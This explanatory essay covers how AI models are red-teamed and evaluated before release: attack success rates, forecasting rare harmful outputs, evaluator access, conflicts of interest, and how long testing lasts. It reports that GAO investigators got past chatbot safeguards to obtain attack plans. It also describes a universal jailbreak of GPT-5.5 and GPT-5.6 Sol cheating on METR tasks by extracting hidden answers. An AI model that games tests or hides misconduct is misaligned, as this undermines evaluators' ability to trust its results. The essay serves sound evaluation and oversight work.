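Automated red teaming applies the fuzzer's loop to an AI model. Testers choose a behaviour that the model should never show, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and often write the first attacks by hand. A generator, usually another language model, writes many more. The target model answers them, and a judge decides which answers show that behaviour. The judge may be a third language model, a set of fixed rules or, for difficult subjects, a human expert. The generator then receives the successful attacks as examples and writes variations on them for the next round, much as a fuzzer mutates the inputs it has kept.

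The generator must be a model that will write attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Anthropic's Claude trained only to be helpful, with no training to refuse. A single instruction to this model could yield 100,000 different prompts. The study omitted the feedback step to keep the samples independent.

AI testers lack two of the fuzzer's advantages. The first is a useful measure of coverage. A language model performs much the same calculations whether it is asked for a recipe or a poison, so tracking whether a prompt reaches new code is almost useless for finding promising prompts. A generator that learns only from successes may reword one good attack thousands of times, so testers have to push it towards variety in other ways, such as giving it a list of topics and tactics to cover. The Good-Turing estimate is also hard to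 apply, because someone would first have to decide which of a chatbot's answers belong to the same "species".

Chatbot testing also lacks a clear result. A program either crashes or doesn't, and LLVM advises testers to make fuzz targets behave as predictably as possible. A chatbot's answers vary between runs, and the judge may misclassify them. These difficulties come from the technology, so an AI developer would face them even without competitors or a deadline.

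### What changes an attack success rate

Automated red teaming usually produces an attack success rate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such rates among the measures that can inform a decision to release an AI agent. But the same model can get very different rates depending on how its testers count.

The number of attempts matters most when the model's answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose two chatbots are each tested with 100 prompts. The first always fails on one prompt and never on the other 99, while the second fails on each prompt 1 percent of the time. With one attempt per prompt, both have an expected attack success rate of 1 percent. If the testers try each prompt 100 times and count it as successful if any attempt works, the rate stays at 1 percent for the first chatbot but rises to about 63 percent for the second (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A published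 rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, especially since an attacker can usually try again.

Judge errors distort low rates much more than high ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers but wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones, so the testers will report a harmful rate of 2.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If 4,000 of the answers were harmful, the reported rate would be 37.2 percent, close to the true 40. Developers can have people check the flagged answers, but this will not find the harmful answers the judge missed.

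The definition of success can matter just as much. Jones and colleagues used several stand-ins for "useful instructions". One was the chance that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. Another was whether an answer contained a keyword, such as the name of an ingredient. This test catches more wordings, but it could also count a safety warning that names the ingredient as a success.

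### Scale's comparison of six models

In November 2026 Scale AI published results that show both the use and the limits of such rates. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that Scale tested six models that September with 1,849 human-written prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. A language model judged the answers and recorded a violation when an answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

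The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44 percent of the prompts, or roughly 810. The closed frontier models, whose developers keep their parameters private, all stayed under 16 percent. The best two stayed under 1 percent, or at most 18 prompts.

Scale sells red teaming to AI labs, businesses and governments, so it benefits if readers conclude that models differ greatly and that measuring the difference takes skill. Some of its customers may also be developers of the closed models that did well. Still, a judge would have to be very inaccurate, or much harsher on one model than on the others, to produce a gap as wide as 44 to 16 percent. The lowest scores are less certain, because a judge that missed half of the real violations could make a true rate of nearly 2 percent look like one under 1 percent.

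The test also leaves out much of what an attacker could do. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, or split a job into harmless-looking requests sent one at a time. Oathout and colleagues therefore recommend scoring whole conversations. They also recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, since attackers use them that way. The single-message results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed.

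A low violation rate also does not show that a model is useful to people who defend networks, who ask for much of the same information as attackers. Scale's wider method deals with this by grading the request and the answer separately. Graders rate the request before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Providing a working scanner, a program that looks for weaknesses, is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Scale also writes four versions of a request on the same topic, each riskier than the last, to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises instead of refusing them all.

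### No failures in 10,000 tests

When a large test finds no failures, the Good-Turing formula is little help because it puts the chance of a failure at zero. Testers can instead work out how high the true failure rate could be before a result with no failures would be surprising. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

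If 10,000 tests find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the tests would have found at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. But if people use the product a billion times in similar ways, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300,000. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure. The bound also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half, the bound doubles.

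The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the tests. This may be roughly true of ordinary customers, at least until they find new uses for the product, but attackers look for the prompts most likely to work, learn from each refusal and share what they find. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards every time. A random test of 10,000 prompts would have a 99 percent chance of missing every such prompt, but once an attacker finds one and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day.

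Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such rare failures from small tests. They measured each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so someone with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer even if the model never gives it. For most prompts the chance was tiny, but the highest chance in a sample rose in a regular way as the sample grew.

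Suppose, for example, that the strongest of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the strongest of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The strongest of 100,000 prompts would then work about once in 60 tries, although the developer has tested only 1,000. Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to the ten strongest prompts in each small test and extended it.

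The researchers tested the forecasts on attempts to get two Claude models, and versions of them from before safety training, to give instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts for the single strongest prompt were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. A low forecast could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

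A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate could be one success in 100 tries when the forecast is one in 1,000. Even so, the forecast can warn the developer of failures that testing didn't find, leaving time to strengthen the model before release. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts are strongest, and they hold only if later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to "non-adaptive" attackers, who do not change their approach when the model refuses. A developer needs testers who adapt their approach to prepare for attackers who do the same.

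## Who does the testing, and what access they get

Human testers, sometimes using automated tools, usually adapt best to a product's defences. Some work for the maker and others come from outside. Insiders can see more of the product, but they answer to managers who want to release it. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but before release the maker usually decides what they can examine and what they may tell the public.

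### In-house, hired and invited software testers

Large software companies employ security teams who can read the source code, question the developers and start work long before the product is finished. These teams may also share the developers' assumptions and feel the same deadline pressure. One way to address this is to bring in security advisers from outside each development team, as Microsoft does.

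In a "black-box" test, penetration testers start with only what an outside attacker would know. In a "white-box" test, the client gives them the source code, design documents or working accounts, so they can get further in the same time because they don't have to spend days working out how the product functions. The client pays for the work, receives the report and usually keeps it private.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a recurring study of how companies secure the software they make. In its editions from the early 2020s, nearly nine in ten of about 130 firms hired outside penetration testers, while far fewer ran a bug bounty. These figures are only a rough guide to how common the practices are, because every firm had agreed to take part and already had a group responsible for software security. Most were large, and many were banks, insurers or technology companies.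 The sample leaves out the small studios that make many phone apps and games, and those studios probably test much less.

Beta testers are customers who try an unfinished version of a product. They run it on more kinds of hardware than a company's own staff could, so they are good at finding crashes, but few of them attack it. Security researchers who look for flaws deep in an iPhone's system are hindered because an ordinary iPhone stops its owner from running unapproved code. Since 2020 Apple has lent a small number of selected researchers iPhones without some of these restrictions, for a year at a time, on condition that they report the flaws they find.

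Researchers can do a lot of testing without an invitation once software is public. Anyone who installs a browser has a copy of the program to take apart, fuzz and attack in private. A chatbot user can usually only send messages to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can record the messages and close the account. Unless a model's weights are open, outsiders depend on the developer for any access beyond what a customer gets.

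### OpenAI's external red teaming

OpenAI begins a round of external red teaming by choosing testers based on what it wants to find out. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the company's staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early results and know where they expect the model to have improved. Ideally, the staff write down what could go wrong in each area, who might cause it and who would suffer. For GPT-4, a language model from 2023, they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they focused more on misleading images and bias. The outside experts can then add to the list or make it more specific.

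OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold spoken conversations, reports more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages. A headcount doesn't show how long each person worked or what access they had.

OpenAI must decide which version of the model to give outside testers. An early version without protections shows what the model could do if the protections failed. But it is harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate its abilities, and their findings may be out of date by the time OpenAI finishes the model. A later version lets testers attack the refusals and filters, but it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the public product. Only the released product has everything in place, so outside testers can't examine exactly what users will get until it is released.

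The interface affects what testers find. Testers can send large numbers of prompts automatically through an API, which lets other programs use the model. The ordinary chat window gives a better idea of how customers will use the model, and a feedback page can show several answers side by side. Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while others get a list of subjects, a description of the attacker to imitate and a set format for their reports. A typical report contains the prompt, the answer, the kind of harm, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and the tester's reasons for choosing that level.

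OpenAI's staff then decide whether each answer breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. They turn some findings into automated tests for later models, much as software teams rerun old failures on every new version. Testers of DALL-E 3 found ways to obtain sexual images, self-harm images and pictures suited to misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers', then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator refused each prompt or rewrote it enough to satisfy the policy. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident, so OpenAI built a test that detects any departure from the preset voices.

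Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the work is expensive, that reading harmful material can distress testers, and that a tester who finds a new attack may spread it. Some testers also benefit in their own research or business from seeing the model early. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer on a subject like biology is dangerous.

The paper also presents external red teaming as independent assessment that reduces real or apparent conflicts of interest. This is only partly convincing, since OpenAI chooses the testers, the version they test and the priorities, and decides which findings count. In this respect the method is closer to a hired penetration test than to an audit. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want companies to combine red teaming with thresholds that someone outside the company sets.

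### From the chat window to the company's files

Testers can find serious safety failures using only the public interface. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The tests triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that experts GAO consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

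GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's trials were too few to reach statistical significance or to compare the chatbots. Four successes in four attempts are still informative, because if these investigators could defeat only half of such products, they would have had a 1 in 16 chance of defeating all four. The tests are weaker evidence of how much the chatbots contributed, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience. The developers didn't know about the tests, so they couldn't prepare for them or choose a flattering version. But this kind of testing is possible only once the product is public.

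A developer can also give testers a model with reduced safeguards, which serves much the same purpose as Apple's special iPhones. Some testers also want to train the model themselves, to see what a thief or a determined customer could get it to do. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but it did not have the final version and could not train the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats the group's warning that it would need both kinds of access to judge reliably whether the released model had dangerous abilities.

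For agents, testers also need to see the steps between the instruction and the result, including the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on testing agents, gives the example that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake along the way. Testers can also see from the reasoning that a model suspected it was being tested, which might not be clear from its answer alone.

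Internal documents allow outsiders to check the developer's argument as well as the model. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a report from February 2026, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on evidence the public can't see, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

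In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, on roughly the same terms as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators station inside the largest banks, though those inspectors have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

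Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organisation gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. Still, the risk of theft gives developers a real reason to limit access, though they can also use it as an excuse.

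### Government testers

Governments can test models without a developer's money, but in the United States they still need its consent. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

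On June 2, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Access could last up to 30 days, before the developer shared the model with other trusted partners. The order ruled out using the framework to require a licence or prior approval for new models.

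A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework for testing AI models was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published it. Outsiders therefore could not tell which results would cause concern or how officials would respond, whereas Microsoft has published a sample bug bar for its software.

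The US government has reportedly also asked that American agencies test new models before the British government's AI Security Institute does. If the release date is fixed, a delay by the first tester leaves fewer days for the second. The American centre would also be testing first with a smaller budget. It receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

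By November the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

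The claim about the White House comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has shown that officials changed a finding. The end of publication is a more definite loss. The Associated Press contrasts the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results, so buyers can compare cars. Only the government and the developers can compare test reports that the centre doesn't release.

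The centre still works with private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI published in October to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. So even the government's tools may come from a company that also works for AI developers.

Some members of Congress want to make government testing compulsory. On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators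 lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. He has a point about clearances, but private evaluators may have more capacity than the government. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is seven times CAISI's annual budget, though donors may pay it over several years.

### Who pays and who may publish

Penetration testers are paid by the company whose software they test, and they may hope that it will hire them again. METR avoids part of this conflict by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR needs that access to do its work, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's results can withdraw access even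 if the evaluator takes no fee.

Developers and outside reviewers have clashed more openly over control of publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any removed passages or limits on access. It had already obtained similar terms for one project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies, none of which had the right to approve the text before publication.

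Anthropic has since divided its outside evaluators into three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations of particular subjects | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove some details and the evaluator can publicly object |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

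Only METR has reached the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to work on evaluations and adversarial testing.

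Anthropic has separate written rules for outside reviews of its risk reports, the documents in which it explains why it considers its models safe enough. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July bars any reviewing organisation with a financial interest in the company. Individual reviewers and their superiors may not have such an interest either, or be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. The company also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. Its board advises on the choice of reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the board's members, must approve it.

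Reviewers receive an almost complete report and are to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the evidence is sufficient and whether Anthropic had good reasons for withholding parts of the report from the public, and they say where they disagree. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. This gives them more freedom than normal penetration testers, whose client can keep the report private.

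The policy is weaker on when a review must happen. Anthropic has to arrange one only if two conditions hold. First, the report covers a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that has helped to speed up AI progress dramatically. Second, the public version omits too much for a reader to properly assess the conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board and trustees decide whether these conditions apply, although the trustees can also demand a review at any time. The company has gone beyond this minimum by inviting METR and SecureBio to review earlier reports.

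The review also comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve a risk report before it goes to the board, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic says it will try to have later outside reviews finished before the board's own review. It publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so a reviewer may be commenting on a model the public has used for weeks. The review can embarrass the company or improve its next decision, but it is a poor substitute for testing before release.

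METR's recent work gives some evidence that an invited evaluator can publish awkward findings. On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower AI development. METR based the estimate, which applies to well-specified tasks, on interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. But Anthropic removed details that would have let METR explain its estimates more fully.

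Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the information was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered because both lead to the same cuts. Competition can weaken outside testing even when nobody is in a hurry, because a developer has more to lose from disclosing information its rivals can use.

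Outside evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them, so a dispute at OpenAI has some importance here. The company announced on October 9 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

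The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. The investigation's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. But employees who believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired may say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for these dismissals. The private interviews that METR wants would help only if employees also knew what they were allowed to discuss.

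Anthropic now supports making some of these arrangements compulsory. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. It also proposes that governments and industry ensure evaluators have enough money and access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei included evaluators inside the companies among his principles for a federal law. The main weakness of the present system is that a developer can withdraw its invitation to an evaluator. A law could remove that weakness if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

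### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that could take over part of that choice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. The companies hope to launch SAFA by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had earlier proposed a standards body with US government backing and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers oversee their own industry.

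The most detailed account of the plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which retells The Information's reporting for Chinese readers. SAFA would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out what companies must do to keep the promises they have already made. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some of them doubted that the government's centre had the resources to do enough, but they had not worked out how SAFA and the centre would divide the work.

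Accreditation would address a real problem, because each developer now decides who is qualified to examine it. An accredited evaluator would depend less on the goodwill of any one company, but would still depend on a body that the three largest customers had created. The lists of possible leaders show how small the field is. They included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on them. If she accepted, the head of an organisation that tests these companies would be advising the body that sets the standards for such tests.

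The plan may also miss some important developers. Meta and many makers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the founders could write standards that smaller or open-weight competitors would struggle to meet. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes any common safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta did join Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, which commits signatories to independent evaluation. But the accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will check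 compliance.

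## How long testing lasts, and which version is tested

Even testers with full access to a product can find only what they have time to look for. Software makers often publish their test schedules, but AI developers seldom do. Most of what outsiders know about AI test periods comes from system cards, evaluators' reports and people who spoke to journalists.

### Beta periods for iOS and Chrome

Each June, Apple presents the next version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and gives app developers a beta the same day. A public beta usually follows in July and the finished version in September, so beta testing lasts about three months.

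Google's Chrome browser has a faster release schedule. Changes go first into Canary, a test version that Google rebuilds almost every day, and then through the Dev and Beta channels to the Stable version that most people use. From 2021 Google released a new Stable version about every four weeks, after roughly four weeks in Beta. In 2026 it announced that from September it would release a new version every two weeks, after about three weeks in Beta.

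Most of this time goes to ordinary rather than adversarial testing. During the iOS beta, app makers check that their apps still run, and customers report crashes, short battery life and confusing menus. Security researchers can also take the beta apart, but its three-month length does not measure how many hours anyone spent attacking the system. A lot of adversarial testing also happens outside the beta period, such as Google's daily searches of Chrome's code.

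A penetration test by hired specialists more closely resembles an outside evaluation of an AI model, because the specialists spend the whole time attacking the software. A test of a single application commonly lasts one to three weeks.

### GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3

The best-known test periods for AI are those of three OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report from April 2025, says that GPT-4 was tested for six months. According to another summary, TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), testers found some of the worrying capabilities only after two months, so a test of a few weeks might have missed them. But the testers had few automated tools and were examining a new kind of model, so a later team might have found them sooner.

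OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team said a week was enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat the experience. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

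To prepare for having only a week to test, the team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because OpenAI could keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But the plan didn't help with problems that take more than a week to find, and the advisers who reviewed the results also had less time than usual.

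The "one week" is a fair description of the tests for catastrophic risks, but not of all OpenAI's testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes external red teaming that ran from early March to late June, including about ten weeks before the May launch. Ten people first tested an early checkpoint that could hold only single exchanges. Thirty then tested a version with some protections, and 65 tested later versions and release candidates. In the last phase, 65 people used final candidates through the iPhone app. OpenAI held back some audio and video features at launch to continue its safety work.

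The Financial Times report also covered o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they had been getting "just days" to test new models. TechBriefly puts the time for o3 at under a week. One tester thought OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, replied that OpenAI had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that OpenAI also pointed to its automated tools, which make testing faster, and to its tests of "near final" models.

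Some testers had more than a few days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects test periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. METR's work on o3 and a smaller model took 15 days according to OpenAI's system card, but three weeks according to METR's report.

### Test periods for newer models

Outside testers have not had much longer with newer models than they had in these older cases. The table gives some of the testing periods that miclchen collected, and one that METR (2026) reported in September.

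| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
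| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The table leaves out cases with no published figure and tests by the developer's own staff, who can begin during training and may spend far longer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside groups that tested Anthropic's newest model before its release in November, but does not give the length of their tests. Outside testers sometimes get no time at all. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

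The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for testing most systemic risks. METR had ten days with Opus 5.5, half of that. The closest case in the table is GPT-5, since METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release. A short period can prevent a test altogether. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release and decided against a formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

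Governments can also delay a release. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes how the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, less than the 30 days of government access that the voluntary framework allows. In November, OpenAI said that it had chosen to hold back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

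Six months of testing would now take longer than the gap between versions. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by mid-November. Chrome's schedule shows that frequent releases do not have to mean poor testing, because testers can concentrate on what has changed. Similarly, when Anthropic explains the risk that a new model will act against its instructions, it starts from its argument about the previous model and describes the differences. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this is almost unavoidable with such frequent releases, but he worries that Anthropic could dismiss each small change and keep using an old argument after it has stopped being true.

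More testing time would not settle every question either. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered neither figure robust. METR was also concerned that later models might get better at hiding misconduct. It thinks evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule that out, however long testing before release lasts.

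### Which version the testers see

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding on release. Each fix makes findings from an early checkpoint a little more out of date, but if outside testers have to wait for the final version, the developer may have no time left to fix what they find.

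OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. It ran some tests of o1 on a "near-final" checkpoint, then trained the model further to follow instructions and format its answers better. OpenAI argues in the *Scope of testing* section of o1's system card that the earlier results still applied because these changes were incremental and the underlying model was the same. That may well be right, but it relies on OpenAI's own view of what counts as a small change.

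Testers can also get a more capable model than the public does. The early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. For a capability test, this errs on the safe side, because if the stronger version lacks a dangerous ability, the weaker one probably does too. This isn't true of a safeguard test, because the weaker version may also refuse less reliably.

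Developers often change safeguards shortly before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not confirm the fix before release because it was unable to properly test the final configuration.

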